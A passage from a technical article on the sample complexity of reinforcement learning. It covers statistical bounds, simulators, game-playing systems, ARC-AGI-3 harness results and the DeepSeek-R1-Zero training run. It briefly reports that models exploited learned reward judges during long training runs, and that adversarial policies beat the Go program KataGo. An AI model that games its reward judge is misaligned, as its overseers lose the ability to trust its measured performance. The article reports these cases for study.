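$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

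episodes. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The answer is about 9,800 episodes per policy, or 19,600 in all.

The comparison takes 20 seconds if each episode lasts one second and 1,000 copies of the environment run at once, but about 16 years if each episode lasts a month and 100 copies run at once.

Because the difference between the rates enters as a square, large improvements are much easier to see. A jump from 50% to 60% needs only about 385 episodes per policy, while a step from 50% to 51% needs about 39,000. It also helps to know the old policy's success rate precisely from years of use. The developer then needs about 4,900 episodes of the new policy and none of the old one, which still takes four years in the slow case. (Old records can sometimes stand in for new episodes too, though with difficulties of their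 own.)

This calculation applies to decisions such as whether to release the new policy or which learning rate to keep. A learning algorithm doesn't have to pass the test at every update. Policy-gradient methods take many small steps that are mostly noise and rely on the useful part adding up, as it did in the robot-arm experiments.

Besides making episodes easier to run, a simulator can reduce how many the comparison needs, because a developer can fix the random seed and give both policies the same shuffled deck or the same gust of wind. Suppose the new policy succeeds where the old one fails on 3% of seeds, the reverse happens on 1%, and the two agree on the rest. The difference is still two percentage points, but about 780 pairs of episodes are now enough to detect it, or 1,560 episodes instead of 19,600. A clinic can't do exactly the same, because it can't restore a patient's starting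 state.

### Failures that have not happened yet

Safety often depends on events too rare to show up in a comparison of success rates. If a policy fails with probability $p$ per episode, the chance of $n$ episodes in a row without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 episodes without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 1%. To get the bound down to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean episodes, which is half a minute of work for the fast simulator above and 25 years for the slow environment. A single failure along the way raises the bound to about $4.7/n$.

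The rule assumes that the episodes are independent, that they resemble those in actual use, and that the policy stays the same throughout. Independent episodes are easy to generate in a simulator, but it is doubtful that they resemble those in actual use. Thirty thousand simulated episodes without a failure bound the failure rate in the simulator, but the rule does not extend that bound to a road or a hospital ward. A system that keeps learning after release violates the third assumption, so strictly speaking the count starts again with each update.

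### The worst case in a small world

Comparing two policies is the easy version of the problem. A learner usually has to find a good policy among a huge number of candidates, and theorists have worked out how many episodes this takes when the environment is small enough to list. They look for the *minimax* number, meaning the number of episodes that the best possible algorithm needs on the hardest problem of a given size. It grows roughly as

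$$\frac{S A H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $S$ is the number of states (distinct situations the learner can be in), $A$ is the number of actions available in each state, and $H$ is the horizon. The accuracy $\varepsilon$ is how far the learned policy's average total reward may fall short of the best possible. The reward at each step is between 0 and 1, so the total reward and $\varepsilon$ are both on a scale from 0 to $H$.

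Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, proved that no algorithm can beat this rate. (A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard mathematical model of such an environment.) Their proof builds a family of problems that are hard to tell apart. The learner starts in a waiting state and chooses when to leave. It then moves down a branching tree to one of many end points and takes one action there. This leads with probability one half to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 at every remaining step, and otherwise to a bad state, which gives no reward. One combination of leaving time, end point and action reaches the good state with a slightly higher probability, $\tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon'$.

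The count follows from three facts:

- There are on the order of $H \times S \times A$ combinations, and each episode tests only one.
- The good state pays out for a number of steps proportional to $H$, so an advantage of $\varepsilon$ in total reward corresponds to an $\varepsilon'$ of about $\varepsilon/H$.
- Telling a coin with bias $\varepsilon'$ from a fair one takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon'^2$ tosses, for the same reason that telling 52% from 50% takes thousands of episodes. That is $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes per combination.

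Multiplying $HSA$ by $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ gives the formula.

The exact theorem has a small constant in front. For a permitted failure probability $\delta$, the expected number of episodes is at least

$$\frac{1}{3456} \cdot \frac{S A H^3}{\varepsilon^2} \ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

Suppose a problem has 34 states, 5 actions and 20 steps per episode, and we want a policy within 0.8 of the best total reward with 95% confidence. The formula without its constant gives 2.1 million episodes, while the proven minimum is about 1,800. The true requirement could be between these numbers or above both. The bounds are therefore poor at predicting how long a project will take, but much better at predicting how the requirement scales. Halving the allowed error $\varepsilon$ multiplies it by four. Doubling the horizon multiplies it by eight if $\varepsilon$ stays fixed, but only by two if $\varepsilon$ is a fixed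 fraction of the total reward.

In *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) proved that an algorithm achieves the rate, up to logarithmic factors. Their algorithm estimates from experience where each action leads. It rates rarely tried actions optimistically, so it keeps trying them until it has enough evidence that they are worse than the alternatives.

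Earlier algorithms also reached the best rate, but only after an initial number of episodes that theorists call the burn-in cost. For the 34-state problem, the best earlier guarantees begin only after a burn-in on the order of four million episodes, so they are of no use to someone who can run only 2,000. The result of Zhang and colleagues holds from the first episode, although the accuracy it guarantees with so few episodes may be too loose to be useful.

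### When the horizon drops out

Much of the factor $H^3$ comes from the assumption that each step can give a reward of up to 1. A longer episode can then earn more total reward, so the same $\varepsilon$ is a stricter requirement. If the total reward for an episode is at most 1, as with a pass-or-fail reward, two of the three factors of $H$ disappear.

The third comes from letting the environment's rules change at every step. An action that works at step 3 may then fail at step 4, so the learner effectively faces $S \times H$ situations. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues note that with fixed rules their lower bound falls to $SAH^2/\varepsilon^2$ when the reward at each step is at most 1. If rewards are rescaled so that their total is at most 1, the bound becomes $SA/\varepsilon^2$, which does not depend on the horizon.

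Researchers took longer to settle whether an algorithm could achieve this independence. Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal conjectured in 2018 that the number of episodes must grow as a power of the horizon $H$. A 2020 result refuted the conjecture with an algorithm whose episode count grew only as a power of $\log H$. Li, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*, then removed the dependence on the horizon completely when the rules stay fixed and the total reward is at most 1. This is possible because a long episode in a small, unchanging world keeps revisiting the same states, so it contains more experience than a short one.

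The bound grows as $(SA)^{O(S)}/\varepsilon^5$, where $O(S)$ means an exponent proportional to the number of states. With ten states and two actions, an exponent of just 10 gives ten trillion before dividing by $\varepsilon^5$. The algorithms with a $\log H$ dependence need far fewer episodes at any realistic horizon. Still, the theorem establishes that a task doesn't require more episodes just because each episode has more steps. A twelve-month treatment is slow to learn from because each episode takes twelve months, but making more decisions within those months need not require more patients, provided the patient's condition has few states and responds by the same rules throughout.

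### What a simulator adds in a small problem

In these theorems, a simulator is a *generative model*, which lets the learner sample any action in any state. Having one hardly changes the amount of data needed in small finite problems.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, showed that about $SAH^4/\varepsilon^2$ single steps are enough with a simulator when the rules can change at each step. Chen and colleagues explain that one factor of $H$ comes from those changing rules. An episode contains $H$ steps, so this equals $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, the rate Zhang and colleagues achieved without a simulator. They add that no algorithm with a simulator can improve on that order.

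| Largest reward | Rules of the environment | Access | Data needed, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per step | May change at each step | Whole episodes | $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes |
| 1 per step | May change at each step | Simulator | $SAH^4/\varepsilon^2$ single steps, the same amount |
| 1 per step | Fixed | Whole episodes | At least $SAH^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes |
| 1 per episode | Fixed | Whole episodes | $(SA)^{O(S)}/\varepsilon^5$ episodes is enough, for any $H$ |
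| 1 per episode | Fixed | Simulator | $S^6A^4/\varepsilon^3$ batches of $H$ steps is enough, for any $H$ |

The simulator's large apparent advantage in the last two rows may only reflect the limits of the proofs, because both rows describe particular algorithms and neither has a matching lower bound.

*From Generative to Episodic* (Hopkins, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an idea that helps explain why reaching states takes so little experience here. If no policy reaches a state with probability above $\varepsilon/(SH^2)$, the learner can ignore it. There are at most $S$ such states and $H$ steps at which to meet them, and each meeting can lose at most $H$ in reward, so ignoring all of them loses at most $\varepsilon$. The learner can collect data on the remaining states by acting, because some policy reaches each of them with probability above that threshold.

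Hopkins and colleagues tested how far this extends by also requiring the algorithm to output exactly the same policy when rerun on fresh data with the same internal random numbers. Earlier methods needed about $S^2A^2$ samples with a simulator and $S^7A^7$ without one. The new algorithm needs about $S^2A$ without a simulator, at least for short horizons. Hopkins and colleagues also prove that most simulator-based methods cannot do better, so the large gap between the earlier figures came from weaknesses in the algorithms.

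For an environment with a few dozen states, then, a simulator is useful mostly because it is cheaper and faster than the real world. This changes when there are too many states to list.

### A lock with twenty steps

A lock that requires 20 choices in a row, each left or right, has $2^{20}$ possible sequences, a little over a million. Only one opens it, and the only feedback is a reward at the end. As with the eight-digit codes, a learner that can only try whole sequences has to search them one by one, which takes about half a million attempts on average.

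Now suppose a simulator can start the learner in the state where the first 19 choices have already been made correctly. The learner finds the last choice in at most two trials. It then starts after 18 correct choices, finds the nineteenth in at most two trials, and finishes with the choice it already knows. Working backwards this way, it opens the whole lock in at most 40 trials instead of a million, and this reduction doesn't depend on how fast each trial runs.

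The lock is consistent with the bounds for small problems. Those bounds depend on the number of states, which grows exponentially with the number of steps in a silent lock because only the full sequence of past choices distinguishes one situation from another. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues cover such cases in an appendix. When there are extremely many states, the factor $S$ in their bound becomes about $A^{H/3-2}$, which is about 69 billion for 4 actions and 60 steps.

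A learner that can recognise intermediate states doesn't need exponentially many attempts, with or without a simulator. If the lock clicks after every correct choice, a learner that always starts from the beginning can find the first choice, then the second, and open the lock in about 20 attempts. A chemist developing a twenty-stage synthesis is in this position if she can test the product of each stage, but if she can test only the final compound, her problem is like the lock that doesn't click.

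Working backwards also requires someone to supply states near the goal. A mathematician can delete the last line of a finished proof, and a robot technician can put a cup halfway into a cupboard by hand. For a problem nobody has solved, there may be no such state to start from.

Local simulator access is a weaker power that lets the learner reset only to states it has already visited. A code repository in a container offers it. It doesn't help with the silent lock, because the learner can return to step 10 but can't tell whether its first ten choices were right. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that local access has proven benefits when a linear formula describes the environment's values, but that theorists at the time knew essentially nothing about local access with general models such as neural networks.

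### An exponential gap with linear values

The lock is a toy example, and it is hard because it has no structure to exploit. This raises the question of whether a little structure would make the simulator unnecessary. In the simplest kind of structure in the theory, called linear, each state and action comes with a list of $d$ numbers, called features, and the best total reward obtainable from there is a weighted sum of them. The learner then has to find only $d$ weights for each step, however many states there are.

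Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, proved that this hope fails. They even added a second helpful assumption, that the best action in every state beats the runner-up by a fixed margin, so that the learner never has to resolve a near-tie. Under both assumptions, a learner with a simulator needs a number of samples that grows only as a power of $d$, $H$ and the accuracy required. Without a simulator, every algorithm fails on some problem unless it collects at least

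$$2^{c \cdot \min(d, H)}$$

samples, for some constant $c$.

In this construction, one secret action is the best choice for as long as the episode lasts. A learner without a simulator can find it either by guessing it from a set of actions whose size is exponential in $d$, or by reaching the last step, where the rewards depend on the hidden weights. But at every step the episode has at least an even chance of ending early, so in a 20-step problem fewer than one episode in 500,000 gets that far. With a simulator, the learner can go straight to the last step. The rewards there are exact weighted sums of the features, so about $d + 1$ well-chosen queries give enough equations to solve for the weights.

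This problem has the same structure as the lock. The useful information is at the end of a path that almost no episode completes, and the simulator gives direct access to it.

The theorem needs a very large number of actions, and Wang and colleagues left open what happens with few. The number of actions in their construction grows exponentially with the number of features $d$, but the exponent is small. It is about $e^{d/288}$, which is 32 for 1,000 features and about $10^{15}$ for 10,000. Large action sets do occur in practice, for instance if a system treats a whole paragraph as one action, but nobody has shown that information is as hard to find in ordinary tasks as it is in the construction.

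An earlier theorem by Weisz and colleagues shows that, without the fixed margin between the best action and the runner-up, the linear problem is exponentially hard even with a simulator. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies Policy Search by Dynamic Programming, an algorithm from 2003 that works backwards from the last step, as in the lock. The algorithm is efficient if the starting states cover the states a good policy visits and the set of candidate policies contains a good choice at each step, whatever the learner has chosen for later steps. If the set is only guaranteed to contain the best policy, the algorithm can need a number of episodes exponential in the horizon. If the set might not contain the best policy, no algorithm can efficiently find the best policy in the set, even with these starting states.

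### Token budgets for language models

None of these theorems describes a language model that writes thousands of tokens before it gives an answer. Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026), in *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, address that case by comparing how long the model may write with how long it needs. Their *relative budget* is

$$\xi = \frac{H}{\mathbb{E}[T]}$$

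where $H$ is now the maximum number of tokens per attempt and $\mathbb{E}[T]$ is the average number that the untrained model needs to reach its first correct solution.

In a worked example, they suppose that a problem takes $K$ separate insights, which arrive at random intervals. With four insights, the chance of a solution within the budget is 2% at $\xi = 0.25$, 14% at 0.5, 57% at 1 and 96% at 2. This gives three regimes:

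- When $\xi$ is far below 1, successes are so rare that the number of attempts needed for each round of improvement explodes. In the four-insight example, once the budget is very short, halving it again multiplies the number by about 64.
- Near 1, successes are common and attempts differ widely in quality, so each round needs the fewest attempts.
- Far above 1, learning is stable but slow, because nearly every attempt already succeeds. To keep improving, the number of attempts per round has to grow with $\xi^2$.

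Wachi and colleagues checked the predictions on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, using the GSM8K and MATH-500 mathematics problems. In the case they show in detail, a Llama model on GSM8K, the learning signal was close to zero below $\xi = 0.8$, and reward varied most when $\xi$ was between about 1.5 and 1.8. They then trained two models with different token limits. Accuracy rose sharply as $\xi$ approached 1 and levelled off after about 1.5. A tight token limit can also lower scores directly by cutting answers off, so the accuracy curve may overstate how much the learning differed.

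In the four-insight example, a relative budget of 1.5 corresponds to a pass rate of about 85%, well above the 50% at which a pass-or-fail mark is most informative. This is because rewards are larger for earlier solutions in this theory, so two successful attempts can still earn different scores. Wachi and colleagues list plain pass-or-fail rewards, which most practical systems use, as an open problem. They also restrict the theory to problems that the untrained model can eventually solve.

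The theory explains why developers usually train a model on worked solutions first. This training shortens $\mathbb{E}[T]$ and can move a problem from the hopeless regime into the productive one. Raising $H$ can also move it there, and requires only more computation if the attempt runs on a computer, but more laboratory time if the steps are physical.

### What a worst case leaves out

Minimax bounds describe the hardest problem of a given size, and most problems are easier. Zhang and colleagues remark that algorithms often do far better in practice than their guarantees, and they prove smaller bounds for favourable cases. In environments with almost no randomness, the total reward lost during learning stops growing at about $SAH^2$, so about $SAH^2/\varepsilon$ episodes are enough. For the 34-state problem, that is 85,000 episodes instead of 2.1 million, ignoring constants and logarithms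 in both. Running code in a container is close to this favourable case, unlike treating patients.

A more serious limitation is the dependence on $S$. The bounds treat all states as unrelated, so experience in one doesn't help in another. Hopkins and colleagues mention that a typical game of chess lasts 40 moves but that chess has at least $10^{40}$ positions. Taken literally, the formula would require more games than anyone could ever play, yet programs have learned to play chess far better than people, because similar positions call for similar moves and a neural network can learn this. The linear theory was an attempt to describe such similarity. Its results show that the wrong kind of structure doesn't help, but no theorem identifies the structure that chess, programming or medicine has.

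The bounds also assume a learner that begins with no idea which actions are good, but pretraining can supply some of that knowledge. A learner that guesses each of the lock's 20 choices with even odds opens it about once in a million attempts. If pretraining makes it right 70% of the time at each step, it succeeds about once in 1,250 attempts, and at 90% about once in eight. A modest advantage per step compounds over the horizon, so prior knowledge can remove exponential growth in the number of attempts needed as completely as a simulator can. But we can't tell from the theory whether a given model will be right 50% or 90% of the time on a new kind of task. Someone has to measure its accuracy, which is likely to be lower where little relevant text exists.

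Prior knowledge helps much less in distinguishing 52% from 50%. A pretrained model may propose an excellent treatment policy on its first attempt, but a regulator who wants to confirm from outcomes alone that the policy beats the old one by two points will still need about 19,600 patients.

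## Experiments in board games and video games

In 2017 the AI company DeepMind trained a Go program, AlphaGo Zero, on nearly 5 million games that it played against itself over three days. Games were the first domain where researchers could have almost as many episodes as they wanted. The amounts they used are a rough guide to how much experience reinforcement learning takes when researchers don't try to limit it. Later experiments that limited the amount of play had quite different results.

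### How much the landmark systems played

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015), in *Human-level Control through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained DQN from scratch on each of 49 Atari games, using only the screen and the score. Training used 200 million frames of each game, or 38 days of non-stop play. The professional games tester who set the human reference scores had practised each game for about two hours. DQN reached at least 75% of the tester's score on 29 games.

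A year later, much of the same team ran 16 copies of a game at once on an ordinary 16-core machine and beat DQN's average scores after one day of training, compared with about eight days for DQN. Running copies in parallel shortened the training time but did not reduce the amount of play. In 2020, Agent57 became the first program to beat the human reference on all 57 games of a larger set, but it needed nearly 80 billion frames, or about 42 years of play. *Human-level Atari 200x Faster* (Kapturowski et al., 2022) reduced this to about 11 weeks of play.

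AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and played 4.9 million games in three days. Each move took about 0.4 seconds, so a 200-move game took about 80 seconds. At that rate, some 1,500 games must have been running at any moment. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned chess in nine hours from 44 million games generated on 5,000 specialised processors.

StarCraft II and Dota 2 are harder in some ways, because players can't see the whole map and a match involves thousands of decisions. DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned to imitate recorded human games of StarCraft II. Each agent then played for up to 200 years of game time in 14 days, in the version that was announced in January 2019 and beat two professionals. OpenAI Five, a Dota 2 system that beat the reigning world champions in April 2019, had played for about 45,000 years of game time. A professional who practises ten hours a day for ten years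 plays for about four years of game time.

| System | Experience | As non-stop human play | Length of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, one Atari game | 200 million frames | 38 days | About 8 days |
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | 4.9 million games | About 1,100 years, at two hours a game | 3 days |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million games | About 5,000 years, at one hour a game | 9 hours |
| AlphaStar, StarCraft II | Up to 200 years of game time per agent | Up to 200 years | 14 days |
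| OpenAI Five, Dota 2 | 45,000 years of game time | 45,000 years | 180 days, spread over ten months |

### What self-play and tree search add

All but one of these systems trained by *self-play*, meaning that the opponent was a copy of the learner or a recent version of it. (DQN's Atari games have no second player.) The benefit is easy to calculate with Elo ratings, the scale that chess and Go players use. A player rated $\Delta$ points below the opponent has an expected score of

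$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{\Delta/400}}$$

A player rated 800 Elo points below its opponent wins about one game in 101, so the result of each game carries about 0.08 bits of information, compared with one bit against an equal opponent. AlphaGo Zero's rating rose by thousands of points during training, so any fixed opponent would have been much too strong at the start, much too weak by the end, or both.

A program trained by self-play can learn to beat its current version but forget how to beat an older one, so OpenAI Five played about a fifth of its games against past versions, and AlphaStar trained in a league that included agents trained only to find flaws in the others. Even enormous amounts of self-play can leave a program with weaknesses that an opponent can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that won more than 97%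 of its games against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, by luring it into positions that it badly misjudged. Human experts could learn the strategy and use it without a computer's help.

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero also got far more than a win or a loss out of each game. Their neural network takes a board position and produces a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$ and a prediction $v$ of the final result. Before every move, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, guided by those outputs, and spent more of them on moves that seemed to lead somewhere good. The share of simulations that went to each move, $\pi_a$, is usually a better guide to the right move than $p_a$ was. Training then reduced

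$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

where $z$ is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss (a small penalty on large weights is left out here). The first term uses the result, which is at most one bit per game. The second trains the network to produce immediately what the search needed 1,600 simulations to work out, and it supplies a target over 362 possible moves at each of some 200 turns.

AlphaGo Zero got its extra guidance from a search that applied the rules to positions that never occurred in a real game. The search ran about 1.6 trillion simulations over the whole training run, so the count of 4.9 million games greatly understates how much AlphaGo Zero used its simulator. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five had no such search, which may partly explain why they played for so long.

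### Two hours of Atari

The opposite experiment fixes the amount of play and asks how good a learner can get. In the Atari 100k test, which Kaiser and colleagues proposed in 2020, a program gets 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games. Each decision lasts four frames, which makes 400,000 frames in all. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) puts that at approximately two hours of play, about as long as the human tester practised. The usual measure is

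$$\frac{\text{program's score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}}$$

so 100% means parity with the tester.

EfficientZero, which Ye and colleagues described in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), was the first program to exceed the human level on average. Its mean score was 194% and its median 109%, close to what DQN had achieved with 500 times as much play. It builds on MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero that isn't given the rules and searches inside a learned model of the game instead. Ye's team made three changes:

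- The model also learns to predict what the next screen will look like, in a compressed form. Every frame then teaches it something, even when the score doesn't change. Removing this part did the most damage.
- The model predicts the total reward over the next few steps and doesn't have to say exactly when each point arrives, which is often impossible to tell from the screen.
- When it learns from old episodes, it trusts less of the recorded outcome and uses a fresh search with the current model to estimate the rest.

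The first change answers the complaint about one-bit rewards. Two hours of play contain few points but 400,000 images.

BBF showed in 2023 that search isn't essential. It reached a mean of about 225% with a bigger network, many updates per step and periodic resets of part of the network. EfficientZero V2 reached a mean of 243% and a median of 129% in 2024, and *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still named it as the best result. Newer work has made smaller improvements. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026), a modified BBF raised the average score from 1,092 to 1,205 on the game Alien, where the human score is 7,128, and from 214 to 292 on Amidar, where it is 1,720.

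An agent that is "superhuman on average" can still play many games badly. *NASDAQ* (2026), named after its learning method, lists scores for each game. When these are scaled using the human and random reference scores in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), the first nine games in alphabetical order average 92% of the human level, but the median is only 14%. Boxing, at 624%, accounts for most of the average, while Bank Heist is at 3% and Battle Zone at 7%.

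The two-hour limit also applies only to the final training run, not to the runs used to tune the learner's settings. Vandergrift and colleagues describe a tuning procedure modelled on that of Rainbow, an Atari learner with 25 adjustable settings. The procedure tests each candidate value for a million steps, ten times the whole Atari 100k allowance.

Human beginners bring prior knowledge to a new game. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey and colleagues (2018) redrew a simple game so that its ladders, keys and enemies were unrecognizable. People took about two minutes to finish the original game and more than 20 to finish the redrawn one. Differences in prior knowledge probably explain much of the remaining gap between people and Atari learners.

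### Counting actions against people

Large language models bring much prior knowledge to a new game, and ARC-AGI-3 tests how few actions they need to learn one. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of turn-based puzzle games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, with no instructions and no stated goal. The controls are up to five keys, an undo key and clicking on a cell. Only inputs to the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves. The designers checked that a million random steps would not solve any level after the first.

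According to *Schema* (2026), there are 25 public games and two hidden sets of 55. A program's score depends on how many levels it finishes and how many actions it takes compared with people playing for the first time. The penalty for extra actions is quadratic, so a program that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline earns roughly a quarter of the credit. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among only the people who completed it.

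*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that a small network trained by reinforcement learning came first in a 2025 preview of ARC-AGI-3, with 12.58%. Leading language models scored below 1% on the full test in March 2026. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (May 2026), a common failure was that a model understood what a single action did but built a false theory of the game around it. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, 99.95% for GPT-6 in September and 100% for GPT-6.2 in November.

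These scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes screens to the model and moves back to the game. The standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it writes. A "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already found a threefold difference for GPT-5.6. The standard scores for the three newer models below come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

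| Model | Standard harness | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the provider adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to continue to need fewer actions than machines even after machines learned to finish the games. According to Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026), ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch, so the secondary figures are less settled than the scores.

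*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a smaller system that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. The system tries short batches of actions, then records in files which rules it has confirmed and which guesses it has ruled out, and consults these notes later. It learns without any change to the model's weights. This is strong evidence that AI systems don't always need far more experience than people to learn something new.

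Part of the saving in actions comes from using more computation. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or some $340 per game if it covered each of the 55 games once, while human testers received about $13 per game attempted, plus a bonus for finishing. Prior training accounts for another part, though how much is hard to say. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that developers may have trained models, intentionally or not, on huge numbers of puzzles resembling those in its two predecessors. Its evidence is that one model used the tests' colour code without having seen it in the prompt. Direct memorisation is unlikely this time because the games are hidden, but a model may already have practised on thousands of other puzzle games, so the count of actions on a new game measures only the last stage of its learning.

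### One copy instead of 128

Vandergrift and colleagues ran several small experiments to show how picking the algorithm with the best game scores can go wrong when the training will happen on a real machine.

The first experiment tested PQN, an algorithm that its makers advertise as fast and that can use up to 1,024 copies of a game, on a simplified version of the Atari game Asterix. PQN trained for five million steps with 128 copies and then with one, using 30 random seeds per setting. With one copy and the other settings unchanged, it learned less well. It recovered when it collected 4,096 steps between updates, the same amount of data per update as in the parallel version, but it was then much slower. If a step takes one second, 128 copies gather 4,096 steps in 32 seconds, while a single machine takes 68 minutes.

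Their second experiment trained PPO for 50 million steps with 20 seeds. The average return rose and later collapsed. The best policy from each run, saved before the collapse and tested separately, scored about as well as many leading algorithms. This is a decent result for a game, but a learner in charge of the water-treatment plant would have been running the plant during the collapse. Its engineers could go back to an earlier policy once they noticed, but they couldn't undo the damage already done. Picking the best policy reliably would also take test episodes, which count toward the experience used.

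Even without a collapse in performance, the way researchers measure scores can make a learner look better than it is. They often pause training and test the policy with its exploratory actions switched off. Vandergrift and colleagues compared such tests with the rewards that two algorithms earned while learning, one on a simulated running robot and one on a simplified Breakout. In both cases the test scores were smoother and modestly higher, but the researchers expect a much larger gap in tasks where one exploratory mistake can ruin the whole attempt.

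The team also showed that game researchers can get worse results if they don't use a simulator's ability to restart from a chosen state. In MountainCar, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. For the first two million steps, some runs of PPO periodically restarted the car at a random point near the goal, much as a learner can open the twenty-step lock by starting near the end. These runs ended with a better policy than ordinary PPO and kept their advantage after the restarts stopped.

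Vandergrift and colleagues cite Dreamer, which learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft, as an example of research that mixes solving a simulator with preparing for deployment. Dreamer plans with a learned model, although it could have used the game itself. Its developers suggested that this ability could help robots learn in the real world, but they trained it on 64 copies of the game at once. A high score obtained this way gives little idea of how long one machine would take to learn, or how it would behave while learning.

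### Known rules, exact scores and free losses

The rules of Go determine the best move in every position, so AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games of self-play gave it no facts about Go that the rules didn't already contain. Self-play was a way to compute the consequences of those rules, and the number of games is a measure of how hard that computation was. A doctor trying a new drug has no such rules, so search can't replace testing the drug to find out what it does.

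Atari learners and ARC-AGI-3 players have to discover the rules, which makes them better evidence than systems that are given the rules. But their rules are unusually easy to discover. ARC Prize points out that its games have "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals". If pressing a key moves a block once, it will do so again under the same conditions, so a learner can find out what the key does in a single trial. This would take thousands of episodes in an environment where the same action works 52% of the time.

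Board games also have exact scoring, and the learner always has an opponent at its own level because it can play both sides. Tasks such as treating a disease or serving a customer don't get easier or harder to match the learner's ability.

In self-play, the learner loses as often as it wins, and the lost games use only electricity. A medical treatment policy that learned at the same success rate would fail half of its patients.

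## Experiments in mathematics and code

A wrong answer to a mathematics problem does about as little harm as a lost game of Go. The attempt is a piece of text, a short program compares the final answer with the known one, and nothing needs repair before the next try. Code takes longer to check because the tests have to run, but thousands of containers can run them at once. AI companies have therefore been able to train language models on millions of attempts, most of which they use once and throw away.

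### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) documents an early large run in enough detail to work out what each attempt cost. The Chinese company DeepSeek took its pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base and skipped the usual stage of training on worked solutions. At every step the model attempted 32 questions 16 times each, and DeepSeek updated the weights with GRPO. After 10,400 steps the model, now called R1-Zero, had made

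$$10{,}400 \times 32 \times 16 \approx 5.3 \text{ million}$$

attempts.

The reward had two parts of equal weight. One was for a correct answer, checked either against a known result or by running the model's program on test cases. The other was for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. DeepSeek avoided learned judges for these tasks because it had seen models exploit them in long training runs.

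On the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, the share of problems solved in a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%. Accuracy jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the token limit to 65,536.

The run used 512 GPUs for about 198 hours. DeepSeek puts the cost at $202,000, which is less than four cents per attempt. About seven attempts finished every second. A single robot that needed an hour for each attempt would take about 600 years to make as many.

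At these prices, DeepSeek had little reason to reuse attempts. It generated them in blocks of 8,192, split each block into 16 batches, trained on each batch once, and then generated new attempts.

### Larger runs and what they have contributed to

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) put the computation for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 3.75% of that used to pretrain the model. Their largest run took about as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, but it used newer chips and trained a model with only 8 billion parameters.

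More recent runs use long programming tasks instead of short problems. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes how two models, Pro and Flash, were trained. About two thirds of the tasks were programming, and the rest included office work with software tools, visual design and computer security. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) gives figures for a smaller run on software engineering alone.

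| Run | Attempts per update | Tokens per attempt | Reported size or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 512 | At most 32,768, later 65,536 | 101,000 GPU-hours, $202,000 |
| Khatri and colleagues, 8B model | Not comparable | About 14,000 at most | 100,000 GPU-hours, 7,400 updates |
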